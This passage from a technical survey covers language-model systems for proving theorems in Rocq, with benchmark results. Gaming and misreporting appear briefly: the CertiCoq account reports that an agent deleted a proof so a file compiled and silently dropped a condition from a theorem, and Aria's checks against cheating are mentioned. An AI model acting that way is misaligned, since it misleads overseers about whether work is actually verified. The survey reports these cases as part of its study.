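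Kasibatla and colleagues also gave Cobblestone hints from the human proofs, to estimate how much an expert's advice could help. With the names of the lemmas in the human proof, it proved 50% of the CoqGym theorems and 43% of those from coq-wigderson. When it also received the human proof's first division into cases, it proved 47% and 52%. Combined, the version without hints and the two with hints proved 58% and 55%, although some of that gain comes from having three runs instead of one.

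### Planning with unproved sublemmas

A drafted proof splits a theorem into subgoals only where one of its tactics does. Many proofs also need new intermediate lemmas, and a model may write a proof as if these already existed. Zhang, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Planning to Hammer*, found an example of this in another lemma from coq-wigderson, `max_deg_remove_node`. If nodes v and x aren't neighbours and both have n neighbours, the maximum in the graph, then removing x leaves the maximum at n, because v still has all its neighbours.

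GPT-5.2 wrote eight drafts for this lemma, and Rocq rejected every one. All eight followed the human proof's plan of showing that the new maximum is at most n and at least n. But each draft cited two to five lemmas that don't exist. Seven also used `<=` without specifying natural numbers, although in this project the symbol compares positive binary numbers by default. GPT-5.2 is much newer than GPT-3.5, but in this example it failed in the same way, with a sound plan and wrong details.

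QUARRY, the system that Zhang, Di and colleagues built, asks the model to state the lemmas it would like to have. A plan consists of such sublemmas and a short script that proves the theorem from them. One plan for `max_deg_remove_node` had four sublemmas:

| Sublemma | Claim | Estimated difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| `max_deg_remove_node_le` | Removing a node never raises the maximum degree (number of neighbours). | 0.12 |
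| `adj_remove_node_neq` | A remaining node's neighbours after the removal can be computed from its neighbours before. | 0.34 |
| `degree_remove_node_preserve` | Removing a node that isn't a neighbour of v leaves v's degree unchanged. | 0.38 |
| `max_deg_ge_degree` | The maximum degree is at least the degree of any node. | 0.51 |

Rocq checks the plan before QUARRY tries to prove any sublemma. QUARRY marks every sublemma as `Admitted`, so that Rocq accepts it without proof, and then runs the script. If the script succeeds, the theorem follows from the sublemmas. The check doesn't show that the sublemmas are true, so a plan with a false sublemma can pass, and QUARRY can then waste time trying to prove that sublemma. A finished proof contains no `Admitted`, since QUARRY has replaced each one with a proof.

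To choose among the plans that pass, QUARRY estimates how hard each sublemma ℓ would be for CoqHammer:

d(ℓ) = θ · φ(ℓ) + β.

Here φ(ℓ) is a list of 28 simple measurements, such as the length of the goal and the number of hypotheses. The weights θ come from attempts at 200 goals from other projects, and training adjusted them so that successful plans score lower than failed ones. One unprovable sublemma is enough to ruin a plan, so a plan's score is that of its hardest sublemma:

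score(plan) = max d(ℓ), for all sublemmas ℓ in the plan.

The plan above scored 0.51, while another scored 0.89 because one of its sublemmas needed a complicated induction. QUARRY pursues only the plan with the lowest score. It tries CoqHammer on each sublemma for up to 30 seconds and, if that fails, requests plans for proving that sublemma, down to five levels. CoqHammer proved the first sublemma in the table directly, and the complete proof has 12 nodes, including the original lemma.

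Zhang, Di and colleagues tested QUARRY with GPT-5.2 and a limit of ten minutes per theorem. They used 100 theorems from CoqGym, 100 from coq-wigderson, and TransBench58, a new set of 58 problems translated from verified Rust programs.

| Version | CoqGym (100) | coq-wigderson (100) | TransBench58 (58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoqHammer alone | 19 | 22 | 0 |
| QUARRY without CoqHammer | 41 | 23 | 5 |
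| QUARRY with one plan per goal | 38 | 35 | 4 |
| QUARRY with eight plans, unranked | 51 | 49 | 7 |
| QUARRY with eight plans, ranked | 55 | 52 | 9 |

CoqHammer makes the largest difference, adding 14, 29 and 4 theorems on the three sets. Generating eight plans instead of one, so that Rocq can reject those that fail, adds 13, 14 and 3 even without ranking. Ranking the remaining plans adds only two to four theorems, which is close to the variation between runs. Three identical runs with a cheaper model proved 28, 29 and 31 of the CoqGym theorems. The closest competitor was PALM, which proved 48, 39 and 2 theorems when rerun with GPT-5.2. These numbers can't be compared directly with those of Kasibatla and colleagues, because CoqHammer alone proved 30 of 100 CoqGym theorems in their test but 19 in this one.

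On TransBench58, QUARRY proved just 16%. The specifications, such as those for sorting programs, are more complex, and even the sublemmas are often too hard for CoqHammer.

### Wrong inductions and missing ideas

The methods differ most in how they deal with a draft whose plan is wrong.

| Fault in the draft | PALM | Cobblestone | QUARRY |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong lemma name | Tries similar names, then CoqHammer | Retries only the part that failed | Drops the plan and uses another |
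| One bad case among good ones | Deletes all the cases if CoqHammer can't prove the bad one | Keeps the good cases and retries the bad one | Drops the plan if the error is in its script |
| An induction with too weak a hypothesis | Deletes the induction but can't write a better one | Keeps the induction, and needs another draft to avoid it | Can state a stronger sublemma |
| No induction where the proof needs one | Can't add it | Needs another draft | Can use it in a new plan |
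| A missing intermediate lemma | Can't invent it | Can use it only if a draft states it | Asks the model for it |

As Zhou and colleagues note, rules that correct names, bullets and single tactics can't replace an unsuitable proof idea. Lu and colleagues examined 100 of PALM's failures and found that in 39 of them the draft lacked a tactic that the proof needed. One of these involved a theorem about a lock server's log. The human proof starts with induction on the log, but GPT-3.5 tried to apply a related lemma. CoqHammer doesn't do induction either, so PALM couldn't recover.

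Induction with too weak a hypothesis is a particular problem for Cobblestone. Rocq accepts the `induction` tactic, so fail-safe mode marks it as correct, and Cobblestone may use its remaining drafts on a case that can't be proved from that hypothesis. QUARRY can avoid the problem if the model proposes a more general sublemma with an induction of its own. But QUARRY generates all its plans for a goal at once, so it can't use one plan's failure to write a better one.

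Proofs with a long series of rewriting steps are hard for both systems because they offer no natural place to divide the goal. Kasibatla and colleagues inspected 14 of Cobblestone's failures and found theorems whose human proofs make progress through `unfold` and `apply` without ever splitting the goal. Five of the 14 human proofs had 20 tactics or more.

*Adaptive Proof Refinement with LLM-Guided Strategy Selection* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes ADAPT, a later system by PALM's developers and others. After each failure, ADAPT gives a language model the failed tactic, the error message, the proof state and a similar proof. The model then chooses whether to propose new helper lemmas, search the project for more material, or rewrite the proof. In one of the paper's examples, the proof needs the fact that n + 1 ≤ m + 1 implies n ≤ m. The file contains only the converse, so retrieval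 would not find the lemma and the model has to propose it.

ADAPT proved 41.3% of 1,171 CoqStoq theorems, 11% more than the best competing system. Its lead was 19% on CoqDev, a set of 1,720 theorems from the revision histories of Rocq projects. The model chooses only from a fixed list of three strategies, and its first draft is based on at most ten retrieved lemmas and theorems.

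## Coding agents that read the project and revise the proof

In a coding agent, the model decides after each result whether to search the project, read a file, edit one or run a program, without a fixed list of strategies like ADAPT's. Software companies developed these agents for ordinary programming, but Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode also work on Rocq projects. In an October 2026 test by Zhou and colleagues, each of the three proved over 90% of 100 random CoqStoq lemmas with a strong model and ten attempts per lemma. In 2024, Rango had proved 32% of the full CoqStoq test set.

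### The agent loop

An agent that has to replace a deleted proof usually works like this:

1. It reads the lemma's statement and looks up the definitions that appear in it.
2. It searches the project for lemmas about those definitions and reads nearby proofs that use them.
3. It writes a proof script into the file.
4. It runs Rocq on the file.
5. If Rocq rejects the script, the agent reads the error and works out what went wrong. It may then correct one tactic, search for a missing lemma or start again with a different induction.

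The conversation stays in the model's input, so the agent can take its earlier attempts and their errors into account. In older systems, the surrounding program made most of the decisions in this loop.

| Decision | Rango | PALM | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which lemmas to read | The program ranks them before every tactic | The program ranks them once | The model searches whenever it wants to |
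| How much to write before a check | One tactic | A whole script | Usually the model's choice |
| What to do after an error | Start the proof again | Apply a fixed repair rule or call CoqHammer | The model's choice |
| When to stop | At the time limit | When the repair procedure ends | When the proof passes, the model gives up or the budget runs out |

Rocq still decides whether a proof is valid, although an agent that can edit files needs some extra checks against cheating.

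The search tools that Zhou and colleagues used match names and text, so the model often has to guess part of a lemma's name to find the lemma. Rocq's `Search` command is more flexible because it also matches the form of a statement. In the earlier example about powers of 2, a search for `_ * (_ * _)` could find `mulRCA`.

Early Rocq agents divided the work into fixed roles. In the agent Kozyrev and colleagues built in 2025, several model instances debated a plan, another carried it out, and a critic reviewed the partial proof. Kan and colleagues argue that a capable model needs no prescribed strategy.

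Agents have also changed how often the model calls Rocq. *rocq-mcp* gives general agents eight tools, including one that compiles a whole file and another that tries up to 20 tactics on the same goal at once. According to *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026), 81% of the proofs that an agent found for miniF2F, a set of competition mathematics problems, needed only the compiler. The tools therefore encourage the agent to write a complete proof first and to step through single tactics only to debug a particular goal. Trying many tactics on one goal, which was Proverbot9001's whole method, is now used for debugging.

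### What RAIN adds to Rocq's error messages

Zhou and colleagues built RAIN, an agent specifically for Rocq, with instructions adapted from OpenCode's. Before the model starts, RAIN indexes the project's definitions and lemma statements and adds the definitions used in the target lemma to the model's input. The model can then search, read and edit freely, and can rewrite the whole script at any time. RAIN differs from a general agent mainly in what it returns when a proof fails.

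Suppose a model writes this faulty proof of n + 0 = n:

```
intros n. induction n.
- rewrite IHn. reflexivity.
- rewrite IHn. reflexivity.
```

Both cases are wrong because the zero case has no induction hypothesis and the successor case needs `simpl` before the rewrite. When run from the command line, Rocq stops at the zero case and reports that `IHn` doesn't exist. The agent learns of the second mistake only after fixing the first and running Rocq again. Rocq then reports that the goal contains no `n + 0` but doesn't show the goal, so the agent has to work it out.

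RAIN improves this feedback in two ways. It temporarily inserts a command just before the failing tactic that prints the proof state, and runs Rocq again. It then replaces the rest of the failing case with `admit`, so that Rocq continues to the next case:

```
intros n. induction n.
- all: admit.
- rewrite IHn. reflexivity.
```

The model now gets both errors at once, each with its proof state:

| Case | Error | Goal | Hypotheses |
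|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | `IHn` doesn't exist | `0 + 0 = 0` | None |
| Successor | The goal contains no `n + 0` | `S n + 0 = S n` | `n : nat`, `IHn : n + 0 = n` |

RAIN collects up to three errors per check. It ignores messages that the temporary `admit` may have caused, such as those about an incomplete proof.

Cobblestone's fail-safe mode uses `admit` similarly, but it keeps every part that Rocq accepted, even an unsuitable induction. In RAIN, the model selects which parts to keep, and it may reject the induction itself after several cases fail for similar reasons.

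### RAIN against general agents

Zhou and colleagues gave each agent ten attempts at each of the 100 CoqStoq lemmas, with a 30-minute limit per attempt. Both agents in each comparison used the same language model and instructions. The costs and times in the table are averages per attempt, including failed ones, on lemmas that both agents proved at least once. For Qwen, the table gives tokens instead of dollars because the provider didn't reliably report which tokens it had charged at a reduced rate.

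| Model | RAIN compared with | Trial success | Pass@10 | Cost per attempt | Time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Flash | Claude Code | 36.7% vs 24.2% | 55% vs 51% | 2.4 vs 5.1 million tokens | 453 s vs 784 s |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | OpenCode | 36.7% vs 26.4% | 55% vs 48% | 2.6 vs 5.1 million tokens | 476 s vs 702 s |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | Claude Code | 89.8% vs 85.7% | 94% vs 93% | $0.014 vs $0.028 | 339 s vs 448 s |
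| DeepSeek-v4-flash | OpenCode | 89.8% vs 86.3% | 94% vs 91% | $0.013 vs $0.020 | 313 s vs 353 s |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 92.7% vs 94.7% | 95% vs 96% | $0.52 vs $0.62 | 214 s vs 210 s |

RAIN leads in trial success by over ten percentage points with Qwen, the weakest model, and by about four with DeepSeek, but is slightly behind with GPT-5.4. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's first script is often nearly correct, which leaves less room for better feedback to help. But OpenAI makes both GPT-5.4 and Codex, and the two may work well together, so this comparison alone doesn't show that RAIN stops helping once the model is strong enough.

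RAIN was cheaper in every comparison, and with DeepSeek it cost about half as much as Claude Code. It would be faster in normal use, because in the test it rebuilt its index for every attempt to keep information from leaking between them.

To measure the effect of the two additions, Zhou and colleagues switched them off and ran ten more attempts per lemma with DeepSeek.

| Version | Trial success | Pass@10 | Saving with full RAIN: cost | Saving with full RAIN: time |
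|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RAIN | 90.9% | 95% | – | – |
| Without proof states | 88.0% | 94% | 13.0% | 26.8% |
| Without multiple errors | 91.4% | 95% | 7.0% | 10.9% |
| Without either | 86.8% | 92% | 25.6% | 30.9% |

Full RAIN's results differ slightly from those in the previous table because they come from a separate set of runs. Its trial success on the same lemmas was 89.8% the first time and 90.9% the second, so differences of about one point mean little. Showing the model several errors at once therefore saves some money but has no clear effect on success. Showing it the proof states probably does help. Without either addition, RAIN's trial success falls to 86.8%, almost the same as OpenCode's 86.3%, which suggests that the extra feedback accounts for most of RAIN's lead over general agents.

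The choice of model affects cost far more than the choice of agent. An attempt by RAIN costs about 36 times as much with GPT-5.4 as with DeepSeek. Ten attempts with DeepSeek cost about $0.14 and produce at least one proof for 94% of the lemmas, while a single attempt with GPT-5.4 costs $0.52 and succeeds 92.7% of the time. Repeated attempts with DeepSeek are therefore better value for users who can wait. At these rates, one attempt at each of the 6,091 CompCert lemmas in CoqStoq would cost roughly $90 with DeepSeek and $3,100 with GPT-5.4. Both estimates are probably too low, because the average costs exclude lemmas that an agent never proved.

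### Older methods with a newer model

Zhou and colleagues tested whether better models alone explain the progress since 2024 by running PALM and Cobblestone with a newer model, DeepSeek-v4-flash. They gave both systems generous limits. PALM had 20 trials per lemma and, if those failed, another 20 with up to 100 retrieved lemmas instead of 30. Cobblestone had 90 minutes per lemma, three times RAIN's limit.

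| Lemmas that both systems could process | Older system | RAIN, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 93 from CoqStoq | PALM: 61 (65.6%) | 84 (90.3%) |
| 71 from PnVRocqLib | Cobblestone: 38 (53.5%) | 68 (95.8%) |

The method matters even when the model is the same. A better model helps PALM and Cobblestone only at the steps where their procedures use it. Within PALM, a stronger model writes better drafts, but it can't look up a missing lemma or reconsider the induction after seeing an error. Claude Code, which contains nothing specific to Rocq, also did much better than PALM with the same model.

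The loop also needs a capable model, because weak models are bad at interpreting errors and choosing useful searches. RAIN's trial success rate with Qwen was only 36.7%, well below PALM's result with DeepSeek.

Agents also use more computation. RAIN used an average of 3.05 million tokens per lemma, with a median of 403,000. Sun and colleagues limited ReCent-Prover to 25 iterations per theorem. It reached its 69% on another CoqStoq sample with about 67,000 tokens per theorem, excluding those used to build its database of lemma descriptions. The two systems used different models, so these figures don't show how RAIN would perform with as few tokens as ReCent-Prover. Extra computation can't explain all of RAIN's lead over PALM and Cobblestone, though, because those systems had more trials or more time.

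### AutoRocq: asking Rocq for missing facts

AutoRocq, which Tu and colleagues presented in *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* in November 2025, still writes one tactic at a time. Before each tactic, the model can query Rocq, for example with `Search` to find lemmas that match a pattern or `Print` to see a definition. AutoRocq also shows the model the whole proof as a tree, with its open goals. If a tactic fails, the model receives the error message and tries to fix it. After three errors, AutoRocq has the model look for more information instead.

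One of the proof obligations from C code reduces to showing that if i is an integer between −9 and 10 and i² is at least 100, then i = 10. AutoRocq searched for lemmas of the form `_ * _ <= _ * _`, found a library lemma about squares, and completed the proof in under three minutes, after 48 failed tactics. A Rocq expert needed 20 minutes and wrote two helper lemmas.

AutoRocq with GPT-4.1 proved 824 of 1,717 lemmas (48.0%) from seven CoqStoq projects, while Rango proved 715 (41.6%). AutoRocq also proved 198 of 641 obligations from C programs (30.9%), compared with about 179 for COPRA and about 139 for Rango. An attempt cost $1.22 on average, not counting the discount that providers give for text the model has already processed.

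In a smaller test with 70 of the C obligations, AutoRocq proved 31. Without the ability to query Rocq, it proved only 21. Removing either the proof tree, the error messages or the record of earlier successful proofs lowered the total by two to four proofs, which could be due to chance in so small a sample.

When Tu and colleagues put GPT-4.1 into Rango, it proved only 8 of the same 70 obligations. They conclude that AutoRocq's advantage comes from its design and not from its language model. The result is weak evidence for that conclusion, because Rango was designed around a small model that its developers had trained on Rocq proofs. With that model, Rango proved about 22% of all 641 obligations, roughly twice its success rate with GPT-4.1 in the smaller test. The swap may therefore show only that GPT-4.1 is a poor fit for Rango.

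Better evidence comes from a later study, *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026), which reran AutoRocq and COPRA on the 641 obligations, this time with GPT-5.2.

| System | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| COPRA | about 179 | 209 |
| AutoRocq | 198 | 247 |

When both used the same model, AutoRocq did better than COPRA, but COPRA with the newer model did better than AutoRocq with the older one. Switching to the newer model added 49 proofs for AutoRocq and about 30 for COPRA. A better model apparently helps more when it can choose its own searches, although two systems are too few to establish a rule.

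### ProofCoder: reasoning before each step and repairing part of a proof

Afonso and colleagues developed ProofCoder (November 2026) on top of OpenCode. It gives the model four tools:

- `check_state` shows the proof state after any line of the script.
- `call_command` runs Rocq queries such as `Search` and `Print`.
- `read_proof_file` opens the source file.
- `edit_proof` adds text to the script. If the model supplies a line number n, the tool keeps the first n lines and replaces everything after them.

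With `edit_proof`, the model can choose how much of a failed proof to keep. ProofCoder also has the model write a short message before every tool call to interpret the current state, explain any failure and describe its next step. Afonso and colleagues call this continuous reasoning. One version of ProofCoder writes a single tactic per edit, while the other tries to complete the proof with each edit.

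For a fair comparison, AutoRocq used the same two models and had access to its rollback tool, which deletes recent steps. The tests used the 200 SV-COMP and 80 Verker obligations described earlier. The costs are averages per obligation.

| System | Model | SV-COMP (200) | Cost | Verker (80) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRocq | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86 | $0.68 | 29 | $1.34 |
| ProofCoder, single tactics | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 111 | $0.52 | 34 | $1.18 |
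| ProofCoder, whole proofs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 113 | $0.35 | 31 | $0.97 |
| AutoRocq | GPT-6 Sol | 94 | $0.18 | 38 | $0.39 |
| ProofCoder, single tactics | GPT-6 Sol | 119 | $0.09 | 46 | $0.29 |
| ProofCoder, whole proofs | GPT-6 Sol | 120 | $0.08 | 48 | $0.18 |

With GPT-6 Sol, ProofCoder proved 60.0% of the SV-COMP obligations and AutoRocq proved 47.0%, and ProofCoder cost about half as much. On Verker, ProofCoder proved 60.0% and AutoRocq proved 47.5%. Some of the remaining obligations may be unprovable.

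Most of ProofCoder's additional SV-COMP proofs concern loop invariants. With GPT-6 Sol, ProofCoder proved 61 of the 121 loop-invariant obligations, and AutoRocq proved 45. These proofs often require the model to distinguish cases by array index and track several memory states. In more than half of the tasks that only ProofCoder solved, AutoRocq had tried the same key steps but failed to finish the proof.

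Earlier systems differed in whether the model wrote single tactics or whole proofs, but this choice made little difference to ProofCoder's success. Its two versions never differed by more than three proofs on the same test. When writing whole proofs, the model receives the proof state only after each larger edit, so it has to request intermediate states. GPT-6 Sol did so 206 times on SV-COMP, compared with 6 times when writing single tactics. Writing whole proofs was still cheaper in all four comparisons because it took fewer calls to the model.

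Afonso and colleagues then removed parts of ProofCoder, using GPT-6 Sol throughout.

| Version | SV-COMP (200) | Cost | Verker (80) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs | 120 | $0.08 | 48 | $0.18 |
| Whole proofs, no reasoning between steps | 113 | $0.13 | 43 | $0.33 |
| Whole proofs, restart after every error | 81 | $0.19 | 24 | $0.40 |
| Single tactics | 119 | $0.09 | 46 | $0.29 |
| Single tactics, no reasoning between steps | 115 | $0.21 | 40 | $0.67 |
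| Single tactics, no reasoning, rollback tool | 115 | $0.15 | 35 | $0.69 |

Restarting after every error hurts performance by far the most, reducing the success rate on SV-COMP from 60.0% to 40.5% and halving the number of Verker proofs. A long proof may contain several mistakes, which an agent can fix one by one if it repairs the script. An agent that restarts has to get the whole proof right in a single draft.

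The messages between steps mainly save money. Without them, ProofCoder proved 4 to 7 fewer obligations on SV-COMP and 5 or 6 fewer on Verker, but its cost rose by at least half. When it wrote one tactic at a time, it backtracked about 0.45 times per SV-COMP obligation with the messages and 2.4 times without them. The version with the rollback tool backtracked about three times per obligation and typically deleted around 90% of the script. It deleted `intros`, usually the first line of a proof, 337 times and wrote it again in about 90% of those cases.

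These tests don't fully explain ProofCoder's lead over AutoRocq. The version with single tactics, no reasoning and a rollback tool was meant to resemble AutoRocq, yet it proved 115 SV-COMP obligations to AutoRocq's 94. Some other difference must account for most of ProofCoder's lead on SV-COMP. ProofCoder lets the model use its tools more freely and relies on OpenCode to manage the conversation. On Verker, the same version proved 35 obligations, three fewer than AutoRocq, so the reasoning and the editing tool may explain the whole lead there.

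### What specialised tools still add

With a strong model, a general agent proves about as many CoqStoq lemmas as an agent built for Rocq. Specialised tools still make proofs cheaper and raise the success rate of weaker models.

The number of tool calls largely determines the cost, as Xu, Ong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree*. Each call is a new request to the model, and each request contains the entire conversation so far. If every call adds t tokens to the conversation, then n calls require the model to read

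t + 2t + … + nt = t · n(n + 1)/2 tokens.

If each call adds 1,000 tokens and resends all the earlier ones, 40 calls use 820,000 input tokens and 20 calls use 210,000, so halving the number of calls cuts the input by about three quarters. Providers charge less for text the model has already processed, which reduces the saving but doesn't remove it. RAIN's feedback reduces the number of calls because the agent doesn't have to request the proof state or find each error separately.

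Xu and colleagues built an agent for Isabelle that edits a proof as a tree instead of as text. In a text file, each edit shifts the lines below it, so the agent has to keep finding its place again. In the tree, each step comes with its own goal, and each edit returns the goals that have changed. On problems that both agents solved, the tree-based agent cost 2.3 to 4.7 times less than an Isabelle agent from Amazon. It also writes proofs in a different language from Amazon's agent, one that leaves small steps to automatic provers, so the savings may not all come from the tree. For Lean, *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) describes a system that divides the work among four specialised agents and costs up to 30.9% less than its strongest competitor on problems that both solve.

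*Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) compares plain and improved Rocq tools on five larger project tasks, with four attempts per task (two for Opus).

| Model | Successes, plain tools | Successes, improved tools | Average cost, plain tools | Average cost, improved tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 7 of 20 | 10 of 20 | $0.34 | $0.16 |
| Sonnet | 12 of 20 | 14 of 20 | $2.63 | $1.44 |
| Opus | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | $2.48 | $1.89 |

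The pattern is similar to RAIN's. All three models became cheaper to run, but Opus solved no more tasks than before. Terra and Sonnet succeeded more often, but these gains are uncertain because there were few attempts. No model solved the fifth task with either set of tools.

Specialised machinery may help more when the statement itself is hard to understand. In the Linux function `hex2bin`, a pointer moves forward by two characters on each pass through a loop, so it obviously never falls behind its starting point. Frama-C turns this into an obligation of more than 20 lines about memory regions, offsets and integer ranges. LemmaNet, which Zhao and colleagues built on AutoRocq, first has the model read the C code and state the property in simple terms. The model then proposes and proves helper lemmas that connect this version to Frama-C's. The main lemma in this example is that if address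 q isn't below p in the same block, it still won't be after q moves forward. LemmaNet can also adapt these lemmas during the proof when they don't quite fit.

With GPT-5.2, LemmaNet proved 298 of the 641 SV-COMP obligations, compared with AutoRocq's 247. It also proved 66 of 300 obligations from larger C projects, compared with AutoRocq's 40. The average cost was about $0.48 per obligation on SV-COMP and $1.20 on the larger projects. AutoRocq proved 25 obligations that LemmaNet missed, and in 12 of these cases LemmaNet's helper lemmas conflicted with definitions in the file. Zhao and colleagues didn't test LemmaNet against a general coding agent, which could also read the C code and write helper lemmas.

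## From single lemmas to whole libraries and compilers

In July 2026, Kan and colleagues ran their system, Aria, on every lemma in several libraries instead of a sample. They had deleted the existing human proofs, and Aria proved every lemma. Other projects in 2026 used agents to write proofs that nobody had written before, including one for a new compiler pass, and to move CompCert from Rocq to Lean.

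### Every lemma in a library

Aria consists of Claude Code, running the model Claude Opus 4.7, and a program that checks its work. It handles each lemma as follows:

1. The program gives Claude Code the lemma's name. Claude Code opens the source file, reads the statement, and looks for relevant definitions and similar proofs.
2. Claude Code writes a complete proof into the file.
3. The program runs Rocq on the file step by step, and stops any tactic that takes longer than 300 seconds.
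4. If a step fails, the program returns its line number, the error message and the goal open at that point. Claude Code revises the proof in the same session, so its earlier attempts are still in the model's input.
5. If Claude Code hasn't proved the lemma after 30 retries, it counts as a failure.

Each session covers up to six consecutive lemmas from a file, because neighbouring lemmas often need the same definitions and ideas. Then a new session starts, since a long history slows the model down. Kan and colleagues chose the limit of six as a rule of thumb.

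The program also rejects `Admitted`, new axioms and new imports, and checks that the lemma's statement hasn't changed. Claude Code had no internet access or version history, so it couldn't look up the deleted proofs, although some of them may have been in the model's training data.

| | Iris, four core modules | RustBelt | RegLang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemmas proved | 4,257 of 4,257 | 217 of 217 | 318 of 318 |
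| Proved on the first attempt | 79.2% | 73% | 75.5% |
| Most retries for one lemma | 28 | 13 | 6 |

The program doesn't let Claude Code run Rocq itself, so when a first attempt succeeds, Claude Code has written the whole proof without seeing a proof state or an error message. It did this for 3,373 of the Iris lemmas. By comparison, the best of the six smaller models that Ryan and colleagues tested proved 12 of 100 CoqStoq theorems in a single draft, though those models couldn't search the project.

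The Iris run took about 380 hours of model time, or 321 seconds per lemma on average. The number of retries is a poor predictor of how long a lemma takes. The lemma with 28 retries came from the module with the shortest average time, which defines the logic's connectives. The slowest Iris lemma took 4.75 hours. The slowest lemma overall was `nfa_ofP` in RegLang, which states that a construction on finite automata is correct. It took 5.8 hours but needed only four retries. In RustBelt, the hardest lemmas concerned copying and releasing `Arc`, a pointer that several threads can share, and the read and write access that the lock `RwLock` grants.

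Aria's perfect score depends partly on its generous retry limit, since with a cap of 20 retries it would have failed at least once. The comparison with older systems on RegLang is also uneven. Rango proved 13% of these lemmas with a small model and ten minutes per lemma, while Aria used one of the strongest models of its time and had no overall time limit. Kan and colleagues didn't test Claude Code without the checking program, so their results don't show how much the program contributes.

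Kan and colleagues also ran Aria on 72 lemmas from three Iris files that nobody had yet ported to Lean. It proved all 72, 90.3% of them on the first attempt and the rest after one retry. The corresponding Rocq files state the same material as 49 larger lemmas, of which Aria proved 75.5% on the first attempt. They conclude that smaller lemmas are easier for the agent. This explanation is plausible, although the change of proof assistant may also have played a part. Lemma size matters for the Iris result too, because experts had already divided that library into lemmas of a manageable size.

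### A new compiler pass, with an old proof as a template

CertiCoq is a compiler that translates functional programs written in Rocq to C or WebAssembly. One of its passes converts programs to administrative normal form (ANF), which names every intermediate result, so `f (g x)` becomes `let y = g x in f y`. CertiCoq can instead use continuation-passing style (CPS), in which each function receives an extra argument that determines what happens to its result. Human experts had spent several months proving the CPS pass correct, but the ANF pass still had no complete proof.

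*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes how Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a proof for a verified compiler in February 2026. Paraskevopoulou first asked the agent to complete an abandoned proof of about 1,200 lines, but it got stuck repeating similar attempts. She then had it start again, using the CPS proof as a template.

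The ANF pass turns an expression e into a piece of code C that computes e and stores the result in a variable x. The main theorem is roughly this:

If e evaluates to v, then for every continuation k, running C followed by k gives the same result as running k with x already set to v.

Claude Code's first version of the statement left out "for every continuation k", and without it the induction fails. For an expression that computes e₁ and then e₂, the proof has to apply the induction hypothesis for e₁ with the code for e₂, and everything after it, as the continuation. Claude Code corrected the statement after Paraskevopoulou pointed out the problem.

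She made several other contributions:

- She decided which case or file the agent should work on next.
- She worked out an argument for one of the hardest cases, a data constructor with several arguments. The translation may store two arguments in the same variable, and she suggested proving that such arguments always have equal values.
- She found errors, such as a file that compiled only because the agent had deleted the proof. In a few cases, she copied the proof state into the conversation, because the agent could run the compiler but couldn't inspect a proof state directly.
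- She corrected two tactics by hand near the end of one file.

The project took about 96 hours from start to finish. The conversation logs record 62.6 hours of activity over five days, with 114 human prompts and 872 compiler runs. Paraskevopoulou didn't record her own working time, so the human effort is unknown.

The February version gives two sets of figures for the proof's length. The detailed breakdown adds up to 7,783 lines for the new proof and 5,294 for the CPS proof that served as its template. Elsewhere, the figures are about 6,000 and 4,200, which Paraskevopoulou repeats in the abstract of the later journal version. The difference probably reflects different ways of counting lines. By either count, the new proof is between 40% and 50% longer than the CPS proof.

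The theorem covers only programs that terminate. For programs that run forever, the CPS proof relies on the compiled program taking at least as many steps as the source, but the ANF pass can remove a step. For example, applying one variable to another takes three steps before the translation and two after it. Claude Code found this counterexample, although it had at first dropped the condition on steps from the statement without mentioning it.

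Similar reports soon followed for other proof assistants. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, an April 2026 essay, mentions a Microsoft team that used language models to verify about 50 textbook algorithms and data structures in F*, producing over 100,000 lines of proof within weeks.

### When the old assumption no longer holds

A template helps only while its main assumptions hold. In *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs*, Shengyi Wang (2026) describes a case where one had become false. CertiGC is a verified garbage collector, a program that frees memory no longer in use. It groups objects into generations by age and usually collects only the youngest generation, since most objects are needed only briefly. It copies the objects still in use to an older generation and frees the rest.

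The original proof assumed that no older object points to a younger one, which is true if objects never change after creation. But if a program can update an old object x to point to a young object y, the collector could miss y and free it while x still points to it. The extended collector therefore records such updates in a remembered set and treats the recorded locations as additional starting points in its search for live objects.

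People had already written the code for the remembered sets and some of the lower-level proofs. OpenAI's Codex repaired the rest and proposed the new invariant that every pointer from an older object to a younger one must be in the remembered set for the younger object's generation. The proof also has to show that this invariant still holds after the collector empties the set for the generation it has just processed. It does, because every live object in that generation has moved elsewhere, so no pointer still needs an entry in that set.

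Shengyi Wang reviewed the invariant and accepted it. Rocq could not have replaced this review, because its kernel would also have accepted an easier proof that kept the old assumption. The theorem would then have excluded exactly the programs the extension was for. A later review found the old assumption in one part of the specification, and Codex removed it.

### A verified program from a manual

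An agent can also write the program, its specification and the proofs. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) tested this in May 2026 with a RISC-V interpreter that simulates 47 basic instructions. The agent, again based on Claude Opus 4.7, received the instruction descriptions from the official manual and finished within 30 minutes without human help.

One of the instructions, JALR, adds an offset to the value in a register, sets the lowest bit of the sum to zero and jumps to the resulting address. It also saves a return address. The agent implemented JALR as the function `exec_JALR` and proved that the address after the jump is even for every machine state, choice of registers and offset. The proof unfolds the definitions and applies one earlier lemma. Other lemmas state that the instruction leaves memory and all other registers unchanged.

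Of the project's 1,859 lines of Rocq, 922 are statements and proofs, which makes them about as long as the code they verify. CompCert needs about eight lines of verification for each line of compiler. The project's lower ratio suggests that most of its properties are simple consequences of the definitions. The agent also chose the properties, so if it misunderstood the manual, the same mistake could appear in both the code and the specification.

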